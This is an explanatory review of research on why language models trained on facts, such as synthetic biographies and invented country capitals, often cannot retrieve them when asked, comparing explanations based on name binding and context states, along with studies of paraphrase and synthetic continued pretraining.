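The exception was very early in training, when patterns from step 500 or 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. By then, the reference model had learned to attend to phrases such as "holds a degree in", which indicate the possible values, and attended less to names. Its attention to names then increased throughout the plateau.

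The researchers attribute the plateau to how a model learns from errors. When it predicts the wrong employer for Finch, the training algorithm traces the error back through the computation and adjusts the weights that contributed to it. To store "FedEx" under her name, the algorithm has to adjust the feed-forward layers at the name. But the error reaches those layers directly only if the position just before "FedEx" already uses information from the name. Until then, much of the error goes to tokens that don't identify Finch, and learning is slow.

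Supplying better attention patterns removed the plateau, which is good evidence that attention slows the model's learning. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the connection from the name to the answer, because the researchers replaced all the patterns at once. Their measurements of attention to names fit the explanation, but they are correlational and don't show what information the attention carries. Models that use a recurrent layer instead of attention also have a plateau, so the difficulty is probably in moving information between tokens rather than in attention specifically.

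This experiment shows how name binding can form when biographies repeat the name, shuffle the sentences and vary the wording, all of which favour it. It doesn't test why models fail after training on fixed text, because even in Zucchet and colleagues' least varied comparison, every sentence contained the full name and the test used statements instead of questions.

Their explanation suggests how training on fixed text might go wrong. If the position before "FedEx" draws on Finch's birth date and university, errors will reach those tokens and the model may store her employer there. That would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's account, but confirming it would require tracking attention and errors during fixed-text training.

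### Uneven exposure

The plateau is shorter when some people appear much more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues numbered the people and selected person *i* with probability proportional to *i*^(−*α*). When *α* is 0, everyone is equally likely to appear, and larger values favour people with lower numbers.

With *α* = 0.7 and 64,000 people, a standard run would contain about 23,000 biographies of the most frequent person and 10 of the least frequent, instead of about 32 of each person. The plateau was shortest when *α* was between 0.6 and 0.8. At higher values it lengthened again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

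When some people appear more often than others in the training data, the model develops the lookup sooner and can then use it for everyone else. But it trains on fewer biographies of the rarer people, so it learns their facts more slowly after the plateau. Uneven exposure therefore helps most when there are many people or little training time, because the plateau would otherwise take up much of the run.

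A model can get both benefits if it trains on a small group first and then on everyone. With 128,000 people, this schedule reached 94.9% accuracy. Another model trained on only 83,000 people covered fewer facts overall. It scored 97.7% on those people, which amounts to 63.3% of the facts about all 128,000.

Zucchet and colleagues think this partly explains why including celebrities in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment made facts about other people retrievable. In their own data, including celebrities helped about as much as using the *i*^(−*α*) distribution. They suggest the effect may have been larger in the 2023 experiment because the other people had only one biography each, so the celebrities also supplied variety that those people's texts lacked.

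### Why learning about new people damages old facts

When Zucchet and colleagues took a model that had already developed the lookup and fine-tuned it on biographies of new people only, its accuracy on the original 64,000 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Accuracy fell further when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the eventual loss of accuracy but didn't prevent the initial drop.

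As soon as the model began learning facts during pretraining, it also began giving confident wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data, though it was less confident about them than about people who were. This adds to the difficulty of fine-tuning, which has to correct these answers as well as teach the right ones.

The model's attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so it probably still looked up facts in the same way. The researchers think new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers. To test this, they trained a small network with no attention to associate 8,192 random vectors, standing for names, with values, and then taught it new pairs. It forgot the old pairs in much the same way as the language model forgot facts. This shows that feed-forward layers alone can produce the effect, but doesn't prove that they cause it in the language model.

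Further training on people already in the model's training data had no such effect. In one test, a model had about 50% accuracy on facts about 120,000 people who appeared less often in the data. Fine-tuning on more of their biographies raised its accuracy to nearly 70%.

Two-stage training also fine-tunes a model on people from pretraining, so it is less likely to cause widespread forgetting than fine-tuning on new people. This is relevant to the fixed-text failure, but the comparison is imperfect because Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on biographies, while Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned on questions.

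### A theorem about stored facts that remain out of reach

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning on some facts makes other stored facts extractable. The proof applies to a model with one attention layer, one feed-forward layer and no information about word order.

Their training sentences are also very simple. After some irrelevant context, each contains a subject, a relation phrase and an answer, such as "Odette Marlow Finch", "grew up in" and "Tucson". Each of these counts as a single token. Three quantities matter:

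- **|*R*|** is the number of relation phrases with the same meaning, such as "grew up in" and "hails from".
- ***K*** is the number of these phrases that the pretraining data uses for each frequent fact. Rare facts appear with only one.
- ***n*** is the number of frequent facts in the fine-tuning data.

A question consists of the subject and a question marker that never appears in pretraining. It contains no relation phrase.

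The proof also assumes that all token vectors are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), so what the model learns about one name has no direct effect on its response to another.

During pretraining, a relation phrase such as "hails from" always comes between the name and the answer. The name therefore raises the scores of both the answer and the relation phrases the model has read after it. When a question marker follows Finch's name, the model may produce "hails from" instead of the answer, "Tucson".

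Fine-tuning corrects this by teaching the model not to produce relation phrases after a question marker. Each example lowers the scores of the phrases that appeared with that person in pretraining. Because different people share phrases, an example about someone else can suppress the phrase that keeps the model from giving Finch's answer.

Suppose there are three phrases, "grew up in", "is a native of" and "hails from", and the only sentence about Finch uses "hails from". The fine-tuning data contains questions about two other people.

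If each of them appeared with one randomly chosen phrase, the chance that at least one had "hails from" is 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. If each appeared with two phrases, the chance rises to 1 − (1/3)², or 89%. When neither appeared with it, "hails from" still scores higher than "Tucson" and the model gives the wrong answer, although it has stored the right one.

The theorem extends this idea to many phrases and people. If *n* is at least a certain multiple of |*R*|, then after a limited amount of fine-tuning, the error rate on facts outside the fine-tuning data is at most

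|*R*| × exp(−*nK*² / (2|*R*|²)).

With 30 phrases, this guarantees less than 1% error from about 14,400 fine-tuning examples when *K* is 1, and from about 580 when *K* is 5. The task gets harder with more phrases in the language and easier with more examples or more phrases per person. If *nK*/|*R*| is below a certain constant, too many phrases remain uncovered and the model cannot extract a substantial share of the facts it has stored.

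The guarantee is very conservative. In one of Xu and Chen's experiments with 30 phrases, accuracy was 38% with 10 fine-tuning examples, 61% with 15, 91% with 20 and 100% with 40. Rank-1 updates, a simple form of low-rank fine-tuning, gave almost the same results as full fine-tuning. They also trained GPT-2 on statements about films and their directors, and its accuracy on held-out questions rose with both *K* and the number of fine-tuning examples.

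In the theorem, variety helps for a different reason than Allen-Zhu and Li propose. The model links the answer to the name even when a person has only one sentence. A larger *K* helps because each fine-tuning example then covers more phrases, including those used for other people. This resembles the celebrity experiment.

Xu and Chen say that their bound explains the success of varied text, but it doesn't account for the failure with fixed text. For Allen-Zhu and Li's questions about birth cities, |*R*| = 49, *K* = 1 and *n* = 50,000, so the bound is

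49 × exp(−50,000 / 4,802) ≈ 0.0015,

or an error rate of at most 0.15%. The actual model got about 95% of the questions wrong, on average, for the attributes other than birth date. Each template had appeared with about 1,000 of the people in the fine-tuning data, so a lack of coverage can't be the reason.

The theorem's assumptions don't hold for that model. Its vectors have 768 numbers, so at most 768 of them can be mutually orthogonal, far too few for 100,000 people. The guarantee also applies only to short fine-tuning, because longer training can link particular answers to the question marker.

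The most relevant difference may be that each sentence in the theorem contains only one fact, so the model has only the name to identify the person and can't rely on a birth date or university instead.

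## Second explanation: whether the question reaches the state in which the fact was learned

A model may link a fact to a person's name and still fail to give it when asked, because the question produces a different context state from the one in which the model learned the fact. The context state is the hidden state at the last position before the answer.

Suppose a model has learned the sentence "Odette Marlow Finch held a position at FedEx". During training, it learned to produce "FedEx" from the context state at the word "at". The question "Which company did Odette Marlow Finch work for?" ends differently and may lead to a very different context state. The model was never trained to produce "FedEx" from that state, so it may fail even if her employer is stored under her name.

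If this explanation is right, whether the model retrieves the fact should depend on the request form, meaning the wording and layout of the request, such as a question, a list entry or an unfinished sentence. Correcting the context state should also make the fact retrievable without any change at the name.

### Comparing the states before an answer

Zhang and colleagues compared context states in Llama, Pythia and Qwen models they had fine-tuned on 10,000 fixed-order biographies. For Llama, average accuracy on held-out people was 74.7% after mixed training and 35.9% after two-stage training. Poor storage accounts for little of this gap, because every model could complete at least 88.7% of the facts in the biographies. The models also correctly answered at least 98.1% of the questions they had trained on.

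For each fact, the researchers took two context states from a late layer, one just before the attribute in the biography and one just before the answer to the question. Much of a hidden state has nothing to do with the fact, so they looked for a smaller set of directions that contains everything a probe needs to read the attribute. They approximated each state as

state ≈ coordinates × shared directions

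and compared the two sets of coordinates. If these are similar, the question has brought the model to much the same state as the biography did, at least as far as the fact is concerned.

For one attribute, 76% of samples exceeded the researchers' similarity threshold after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training. Most samples in Pythia and Qwen also had high similarity after mixed training and low similarity after two-stage training.

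The way the researchers chose the directions makes these percentages less impressive. They preferred directions in which the difference between the two states varied little when the probe read the answer correctly and a lot when it didn't. This choice guaranteed some association between low similarity and failure, and the two-stage models failed more often.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. They trained one probe on biography states and another on question states, then tested each on the other kind. Each performed about as well as the probe trained on that kind. The models therefore seem to represent an attribute in the same way in both kinds of text. When a model fails to answer a question, the attribute is probably missing from the context state, rather than present in a form found only in biography states.

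The context state also depends on the relation words, which specify the kind of fact. A probe trained to read people's jobs from the state just before the job did far worse when applied to the state just before the birth date, although the same name precedes both. Models recovered more attributes from a short trigger, such as "Odette Marlow Finch's job is", after mixed training than after two-stage training. Models seem to need both the name and the relation words to retrieve a fact.

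### What the two kinds of text do to the weights

Zhang and colleagues trace the difference in states to the gradients. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's error on an example. The gradients from a biography and a question agree if they would change the same weights in the same way.

The researchers tracked this agreement during training, alongside the similarity of the context states. They think mixed training makes the gradients more consistent, which in turn makes the states more alike. In two-stage training, the model finishes training on the biographies before it sees any questions, so nothing pushes it to store facts in a way that also helps it answer questions.

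The 2025 version of their paper concentrated on weights that both kinds of text influence strongly. It defined the influence of a set of texts on one weight as

influence = sum over the texts of (learning rate × gradient for that weight).

A weight counted as shared if it was among both the 100 million that biographies influenced most and the 100 million that questions influenced most. Fewer than 2% of all weights were shared.

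Resetting Llama's shared weights to their pre-fine-tuning values reduced accuracy on held-out people from 74.7% to 8.7% after mixed training, but only from 35.9% to 29.2% after two-stage training. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen weights did not cause a comparable drop. The 2026 revision treats the shared weights as a by-product of consistent gradients.

The mixed-trained model depends on these weights, but they are not specific to facts learned from biographies. The researchers also copied small sets of fine-tuned weights into the original model to find which were enough to answer questions. For people whose questions were in the training data, leaving out the shared weights lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points after either kind of training. The shared weights therefore also help a two-stage model give answers it has simply memorised.

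### Learning a request form before the facts

Measuring states and gradients can't establish that the context state causes the failure. Jang and colleagues (October 2026) provide better evidence, because they changed the model's exposure to request forms while keeping its training on the facts identical.

Their two models differed only in the first stage of training, which covered the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One was trained only on statements, and the other on five forms of each fact: a statement, a short label, a question, a dialogue and an instruction. In the second stage, the researchers placed statements about another 1,000 countries roughly seven sentences apart in Wikipedia text, and trained both models on each new fact about 11 times.

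The second stage was identical for both models, so any difference in how well they retrieved the new capitals must come from the first stage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for 300 of the new countries, averaged over eight training runs. Neither model had trained on any of the exact forms in the table except the one in the first row.

| Request | Model trained on statements | Model trained on five forms |
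|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |

The statement-trained model gave nearly every capital after "The capital of X is" but almost none after "The capital of X:". Changing the list entry to "- Capital of X is" raised the success rate to 94.8%. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request made little difference, so the words near the answer seem to matter most.

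The pattern also appeared with currencies, populations, founders of organisations and birth years, and in models from other families. With capitals, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 4.8% to 99.7% on the list entry when its earlier training included all five forms. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 60.3%, so it already handled the list form fairly well. The effect depends on what a model has learned about request forms in pretraining.

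### What carries over to new facts

The earlier training can help even when its answers are wrong. Jang and colleagues trained one model on labels that paired each country with another country's capital, and a second on currencies. Both models then learned the new capitals from statements. The table gives average accuracy on "- Capital of X:" and "The capital of X:".

| Earlier training | Accuracy on new capitals (%) |
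|---|---|
| Statements of capitals | 1.2 |
| Capitals in five forms | 98.5 |
| Wrong capitals | 68.1 |
| Currencies | 94.4 |

The models can't have learned the new capitals from wrong answers about other countries or from currencies, so they must have learned something general about responding to a label. Wrong answers may not be the reason for the lower score of 68.1%, because the training with wrong answers used only one form and the researchers didn't match its length to that of the five-form training.

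A few examples produce some of the benefit. In another experiment, the earlier training used only statements, but the researchers wrote some of the new facts in the five forms during the second stage. They then tested the model on facts that it had seen only as statements. When 1% of the new facts appeared in the five forms, accuracy on the list entry rose from zero to 12.2%. It reached 38.1% with 5% and 74.4% with 20%. When the researchers instead reworded 5% of the facts as other statements, accuracy reached only 0.3%, so the benefit came from practice with requests rather than from variety in general.

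### Requests that stay hard

"X's capital is" and "X capital:" remained difficult even after training on five forms. Jang and colleagues point out that neither shares a pair of adjacent tokens with any form from the earlier training. They also tested the statement-trained model on 16 forms, and accuracy rose as more of the request's final words matched the end of "The capital of X is". It averaged 2% with one matching word, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four.

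Word order may also explain this. The three forms with one matching word and the two that stayed hard after training on five forms all put the country before "capital", as in "For X, the capital is". Every form used in training puts the country after "capital". In those texts, the model has already processed the word "capital" when it reaches the country's name, so it may have attached the answer to "capital of X" rather than to X alone.

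If so, these requests fail partly because the model has not linked the fact to the name alone, which is closer to the first explanation. The wording matters too, since "The main city of X is" succeeded only 18.7% of the time even though the country comes last. Varying the order and the matching words separately would show how much each contributes.

### Replacing the context state

To test whether the context state causes the failure, Jang and colleagues replaced it while the statement-trained model was processing a request. They ran the model on "The capital of X is" and saved its context state at one layer. They then ran it on "- Capital of X:", replaced the state at the colon with the saved one, and ran the remaining layers as usual.

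Putting the statement's state into the list entry restored nearly all the answers at layer 4, whereas replacing the state at the country's name restored none at any of the seven layers tested. Putting the list entry's state into the statement reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

The replacement state didn't have to come from a request about the same fact. The table gives accuracy on the list entry for replacement states from different sources.

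| Source of the state | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The same capital | 96.3 | 77.9 |
| Another country's capital | 95.1 | 70.1 |
| A statement about a currency | 94.6 | 75.7 |
| A statement about a population | 92.8 | 73.5 |
| "The weather today is" | 73.4 | 1.8 |
| Random numbers | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The second row is the best evidence that the model had already linked the capital to the country. A state from a request about another country doesn't contain the capital of X, yet the model still produced it. The later layers must have got it from the rest of the prompt, where only the name identifies X. The fact was therefore available through the name, but the original context state kept the model from retrieving it.

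Part of the effect comes from a change of punctuation. At the first layer, replacing the state is equivalent to changing the final colon to "is". At layer 4, the state from "The weather today is" restores most of the answers. By layer 6 it restores hardly any, while states from sentences that name a country still restore at least 70%. The useful part of the context state therefore begins as information about the last word and later also depends on the name.

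### A single direction

Much of this effect comes from one direction in the space of hidden states. Jang and colleagues constructed it from requests that mention neither capitals nor any other real relation:

direction = state after "The value of X is" − state after "The value of X:"

They averaged this difference over many country names and added it to the context state of a failing request:

new state = old state + strength × direction

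They set the strength so that the change was as large as the average difference between the states for statements and those for the failing request form. Accuracy rose from zero to 92.1% on "- Capital of X:" and from 2.4% to 98.3% on "The capital of X:".

In the opposite test, adding the average difference between statement and list states restored 94.5% of the answers. After the "value" direction was removed from that difference and the rest was scaled back to full size, adding it restored only 1.0%. Removing other directions with the same overlap caused a smaller drop.

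The direction isn't specific to one kind of fact. A direction taken from a model trained on birth years worked almost as well for capitals (91.0%) as the capitals' own direction. In the Qwen model, however, accuracy was 94.4% even after the direction was removed. That model could already answer many list requests and seems to have other ways of doing so.

### Changing the state while the model learns

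These replacements show that the context state controls retrieval after the model has learned a fact. Jang and colleagues also tested whether the state present during learning affects which requests can later retrieve the fact.

They again trained a model on statements about new capitals, but at layer 4 they shifted the context state just before each capital. Each shift was the average difference, across other countries, between the state for another request form and the state for a statement. For each sentence, they randomly chose the shift for a list entry, a label or a question, or no shift. The training text stayed the same.

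After training, they tested the model without shifting its state, using "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate the shifts. The table compares the results with those for shifts of the same size in random directions.

| Model and facts | No shift | Random shift | Shift towards another form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters, capitals | 2.4 | 10.0 | 94.3 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion, capitals | 26.6 | 33.2 | 90.4 |
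| Qwen, 1.5 billion, capitals | 48.2 | 72.2 | 99.3 |
| Pythia, 410 million, birth years | 24.6 | 44.5 | 98.3 |

Accuracy on ordinary statements stayed above 99% with every kind of shift. The model learned the facts equally well from the same words, and only the state from which it learned to produce them differed. This directly supports the second explanation.

The result also suggests why experience with several forms helps. In the model with that experience, "The capital of X is" and "- Capital of X:" led to similar context states, while in the statement-trained model the two states grew further apart in later layers. If two requests produce similar states, a model that learns to answer one also learns to answer the other.

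The list entry, the label, the question and the test request in this experiment all end in a colon. The shifts may therefore have taught the model to answer after a colon, rather than in any new form. Testing the same model on "X's capital is" would show whether the benefit extends to a request without a colon.

### Whether the two explanations describe one failure

In both explanations, a model gives a fact when its hidden states are sufficiently like those in which it learned the fact. The first says that a question about Finch lacks the earlier facts that the model used to identify her, whereas in the second the model can identify her, but the question doesn't put it in a context state from which it has learned to answer.

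The first explanation doesn't fit Jang and colleagues' main result, because their isolated statements gave the model no earlier facts to rely on. The successful replacements with another country's state also show that the name was enough to find the capital. (The requests that put the name first may be an exception.)

The second explanation does not easily explain the results for the fixed-text biographies, because *Physics of Language Models* had already trained its model on the same six questions about 50,000 other people. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, writing 200 of the 1,000 new facts in other forms was enough to raise accuracy on the list entry to 74.4%.

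The timing of the practice could matter, because Jang and colleagues' model was trained on the other forms while it was learning the facts, whereas the biography model was trained on questions only afterwards. But in Wu and colleagues' experiment, which also presented facts in isolation, a little fine-tuning after memorisation made them retrievable. The failure of later practice with fixed biographies therefore suggests a problem other than timing, though the comparison isn't decisive because the data and models also differ in size and pretraining.

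The second failure may explain the birth-date results in the fixed-text experiment. The model got most birth-date questions wrong even though no other fact comes between the name and the date, so missing facts can't be the reason. The model may have learned to produce the date from the name together with a phrase such as "entered the world on", which the question doesn't contain.

Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to assign to either explanation. When they took the model's state before an attribute in a biography, the model had processed the earlier facts about that person. The question contained only the person's name and the kind of fact requested. A difference between the two states could therefore come from the new wording or from the absence of those earlier facts.

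One of their checks suggests that the absence of the other biographical facts matters more than the question form. A probe could read the attribute about equally well from the question and from a short statement about the same person and attribute, such as "Odette Marlow Finch's job is", when neither input included the rest of the biography. If this also holds for the two-stage models, the question form can't be the main reason for their low accuracy.

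### Moving a fact to a later sentence

In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of earlier text by moving a sentence within a document. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on a mix of documents and questions about some of those documents. The models answered fewer questions correctly about a sentence when it appeared later, in both synthetic biographies and Wikipedia articles. The wording of the sentence and the question stayed the same, and the models practised answering questions throughout fine-tuning.

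They also measured how well the models predicted the moved sentence. The predictions were almost perfect when the models were given the preceding text. Without it, the predictions were worse the later the sentence had appeared in the training document. The models had come to rely on the earlier text. An unfamiliar form of request can't explain the decline, because the models were completing the original statement.

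Saito and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing some input tokens with random ones during training while keeping the original text as the prediction target. On ordinary Wikipedia articles, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.9% to 60.1% for facts in the first sentence and from 6.3% to 26.9% for facts in the second. They think the noise stops the model from relying too heavily on particular earlier words.

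The improvement is consistent with both explanations, because random tokens can replace earlier facts as well as the words just before the answer. These replacements make the earlier facts less reliable and also expose the model to more varied context states. The experiment with moved sentences is better evidence for the first explanation.

### A failure at the name

Context states also don't explain every case in which a model has stored the facts but fails to answer correctly. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on biomedical and academic facts and then asked questions that combine two of them. For example, a question might require identifying which protein an embryo expresses and then naming a drug that targets it.

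A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model recalled 99.8% of the single biomedical facts but answered only 7.8% of these two-step questions. The researchers then copied the hidden state at the starting entity's name from one layer to another within the same question. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 44.0%, compared with 15.0% when they used a state from an unrelated fact.

Changing the state at the name therefore helps with two-step questions, although it did nothing for the list of capitals. Dai and colleagues suggest that the model has the information, but not in the layers where it needs it for the second step. It makes sense to treat this problem, an unfamiliar request form, and a model's reliance on earlier facts as separate failures, though more than one may affect the same answer.

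### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To separate the first two failures, researchers could fine-tune one fixed-text model on questions about other people, as in the original experiment, and then ask it for Finch's university in four ways, using each of the two request forms with and without the earlier facts. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone causes the failure.

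| Prompt | Model relies on earlier facts | Question form is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Name, birth date and birth city, then "She took her degree at" | Correct | Correct |
| Name, birth date and birth city, then the question | Correct | Wrong |
| Name alone, then "She took her degree at" | Wrong | Correct |
| Name alone, then the question | Wrong | Wrong |

The two middle rows are decisive. If the model failed on both, it would need the earlier facts and the familiar wording together. The third prompt is slightly unnatural because the model has never seen that sentence directly after the name. The researchers should therefore give the same prompts to a model trained on varied text. If that model succeeded, the odd layout would be a poor explanation for the fixed-text model's failure.

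A second test would replace the context state in the question about Finch with one from another person's biography. The researchers could save that state just before the university's name, at an early layer where it doesn't yet contain the answer. If the question form is the only obstacle, the model should answer "Oberlin College", just as it produced the right capital with another country's state. If the model needs Finch's birth date and birth city to find her university, it should still fail, because a state from someone else's biography can't supply them.

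## How much variation is enough outside the biography setting

Studies of more natural text disagree about whether rewording helps, partly because they use "more variation" to mean different things. None has found a number of rewordings at which facts suddenly become retrievable.

For a fact such as Odette Marlow Finch's job at FedEx, the number of exposures is how often the model trains on any statement of the fact. The number of wordings is how many different sentences state it, and the number of contexts is how many different sets of facts and ideas surround it. Training text can also vary in its request forms, for example by including a question about Finch's employer. In the biography experiments, five rewordings in a fixed order changed the number of wordings, five shuffles of the same sentences changed the number of contexts, and the number of exposures stayed at about 540.

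### An apparent conflict over paraphrase

Varied text raised held-out accuracy on the biographies from 9.7% to 96.6%. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found no such benefit from paraphrase.

The researchers took a partly pretrained version of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and continued training it on its usual data. They added Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-4 had written about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The model trained on 40 of these passages ten times each in the same words, and on 40 others in ten different wordings each. Exposures to a given passage were 100 training steps apart in both cases.

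The researchers then measured the probability the model assigned to the last words of test sentences. Some sentences came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some combined several facts. Identical copies raised these probabilities more than paraphrases did, even for the paraphrased test sentences. The gain from identical copies also faded faster, and by the end of the experiment the gains were about the same for both groups of passages.

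The table shows how quickly the gains faded for a model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the percentage of the peak gain that the model lost each time the number of steps since the last exposure grew tenfold.

| Batch size | Test sentence | Identical copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Exact | 25 | 21 |
| 2,048 | Paraphrased | 25 | 23 |
| 2,048 | Combining facts | 20 | 15 |
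| 128 | Exact | 31 | 31 |
| 128 | Paraphrased | 29 | 32 |
| 128 | Combining facts | 26 | 26 |

The differences are modest even at the larger batch size. The two conditions also used different passages, so some of the gap may come from the passages.

### Whether batch size explains the conflict

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, think the two studies disagree because of batch size, the number of stretches of text a model processes before each update of its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 stretches, or about 49,000 tokens, while Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 longer stretches, or about 4.2 million tokens.

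Lee and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on six documents and filled the rest of each batch with general web text. With a batch size of 64, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on identical copies got better at drawing inferences from the documents for about 20 exposures, then got sharply worse. When they alternated the original with nine paraphrases, the model kept improving for about 40 exposures. With a batch size of 256, identical copies worked nearly as well as paraphrases.

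The researchers conclude that the general text in a large batch keeps the model from overfitting to the documents, which leaves little overfitting for paraphrases to prevent. On facts that the documents state directly, paraphrases helped the models with at least 7 billion parameters at small batch sizes. At a batch size of 256, paraphrases did worse than identical copies in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

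The explanation fits these results better than it fits the two earlier studies. Chang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a batch size of 128, where paraphrasing should have had a clearer advantage, but paraphrasing did not slow forgetting at all. They also restarted the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, so the comparison isn't perfect. Allen-Zhu and Li's batches contained only biographies, so larger batches would not have added any general text. When they mixed in general text, the retrieval problem remained.

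Other differences between the studies look more important. Chang's team stopped after ten exposures, whereas the biography model was trained on each fixed text about 540 times. In Lee's experiment, identical copies became harmful only well after ten exposures. Chang's team also tested the model only on completing statements, which is closer to testing storage than extractability.

The passages were also easier to learn from. The instructions required GPT-4 to begin and end every sentence with a named entity and to avoid pronouns. This resembles repeating the full name in the biographies, which helped even when each person had only one fixed biography. OLMo had also already trained on at least 170 billion tokens of ordinary text. If the celebrity experiment is a guide, it may have learned from that text to store facts under names, which would leave less for paraphrases to add.

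So the studies are consistent with each other. Ten paraphrases can make little difference to how well a pretrained model completes sentences, even though five varied biographies make a large difference to whether a model trained from scratch can answer questions.

### Paraphrases compared with explanations

In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues compared paraphrases with texts that explain the same material in another way, which they call auxiliary views. They collected 12 computer science papers, 12 court opinions and 12 medical case reports that were not in OLMo-2's pretraining data. They then used language models to rewrite each document as textbook chapters, blog posts and exchanges in the style of a question-and-answer site.

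A paraphrase mostly changes the wording of a document, paragraph by paragraph. An auxiliary view also changes the context, for example by introducing an equation through an analogy or answering a student's question about it. The researchers kept the total number of tokens about the documents the same, so every auxiliary view replaced some repetition of the original or its paraphrases.

The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly. In this version of the experiment, the researchers resumed the model's original pretraining for 100 steps, with a batch size of 1,024.

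| Text about the documents | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Originals | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

Nine paraphrases barely helped, while auxiliary views helped with both kinds of question. The improvement on stated facts is surprising because only 33% of the exact phrases tested as facts appear anywhere in the auxiliary views, compared with 70% in the originals.

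The model trained only on auxiliary views was also the worst of the four trained models at completing factual statements with the exact phrase. It had learned the wording less well, but it picked the right answer to multiple-choice questions more often. The gap between storage and extractability is milder here, partly because a multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer, which is easier to recognise than to produce.

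The benefit of adding auxiliary views to paraphrases was small or absent at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size up to 32 billion. In five other models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, adding these views raised accuracy on stated facts by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points.

The format of the training text seems to have mattered little here. Models trained only on textbook chapters, question-and-answer exchanges or blog posts scored 39.4%, 39.8% and 38.8% respectively on stated facts, and a model trained on a mixture of all three scored 39.8%. An effect may have gone undetected, however, because each test prompt included five worked examples that showed the model how to respond.

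The researchers had several language models write the auxiliary views, producing eleven sets of 0.35 to 1.10 million words. They repeated the smaller sets more often to fill the same training budget. Accuracy on stated facts ranged from 38.5% to 40.5% and tended to be higher for the larger sets, with a correlation of 0.68. Three times as much distinct text was associated with a gain of about one percentage point. The models that wrote the views also differed in other ways, but their knowledge of the subject did not predict how well the trained model did.

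### How accuracy grows with the amount of text

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, measured the effect of quantity over a much wider range. They started with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens and generated 455 million tokens from them, about 350 times as much text.

The EntiGraph method first has GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in a document, then asks it to discuss how two or three of them are related in that document. For Finch's biography, the list would contain her name and six attributes, which form 21 pairs and 35 triples. Six of the pairs join her name to an attribute. The other 15 join two attributes and would produce texts about, say, FedEx and Memphis.

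After continued pretraining on this text, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% when a search system supplied relevant passages. Training on the documents themselves instead lowered the original model's accuracy.

When the researchers trained on smaller samples of the generated text, accuracy grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. Each doubling added about the same number of points, with no threshold at which the facts suddenly became available.

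Paraphrases improved accuracy more slowly than EntiGraph text. Yang and colleagues used three prompts, for easy, medium and hard rewrites, and stopped at 38 million tokens, about 29 times the length of the originals. At that point the model was clearly behind one trained on the same amount of EntiGraph text. They attribute the gap to a lack of diversity in the paraphrases, but because they stopped there, the experiment doesn't show where paraphrasing would level off.

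#### Why relating entities might help

They explain the growth with a mathematical model in which each fact is a link between two entities. Suppose a story states that a captain commands a ship and, fifty pages later, that the ship carries a stolen engine. A language model trained on the story may learn both links without learning that the captain has the engine. EntiGraph eventually prompts for a text about the captain and the engine, which states the missing link.

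If each generated text has a probability *a* of stating a particular link, the chance that at least one of *t* texts states it is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*t*.

A link with a probability of 1 in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing within 100 texts. One with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 1% chance by then, and needs 10,000 texts to reach 63%. Documents contain links of both kinds and many in between, so accuracy keeps rising as the text grows. Adding them up gives

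accuracy ≈ *p* + *C* × (1 − Σ *μ*(*k*)(1 − *a*ₖ)^*t*),

where *p* is the share of all possible links that the documents state directly, *C* sets how much the generated text can eventually add, and *μ*(*k*) is the share of those additional links that have probability *a*ₖ.

The formula predicts that accuracy will eventually stop rising, because rewriting can't supply links that don't follow from the documents. In the simplest version, where the stated links are random and each entity has two on average, the ceiling *C* is about 63%. The formula fits the measured accuracies closely, but a sum of so many exponential terms could fit most smoothly rising curves.

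In this theory, paraphrases add nothing because they repeat the same links. But the theory also assumes that a language model knows every link it was trained on. The fixed-text biographies are a clear counterexample, because a language model trained on them fails to give an employer that the text stated 540 times. The theory can explain why relating entities helps with questions about a story's plot, but not why this recall fails.

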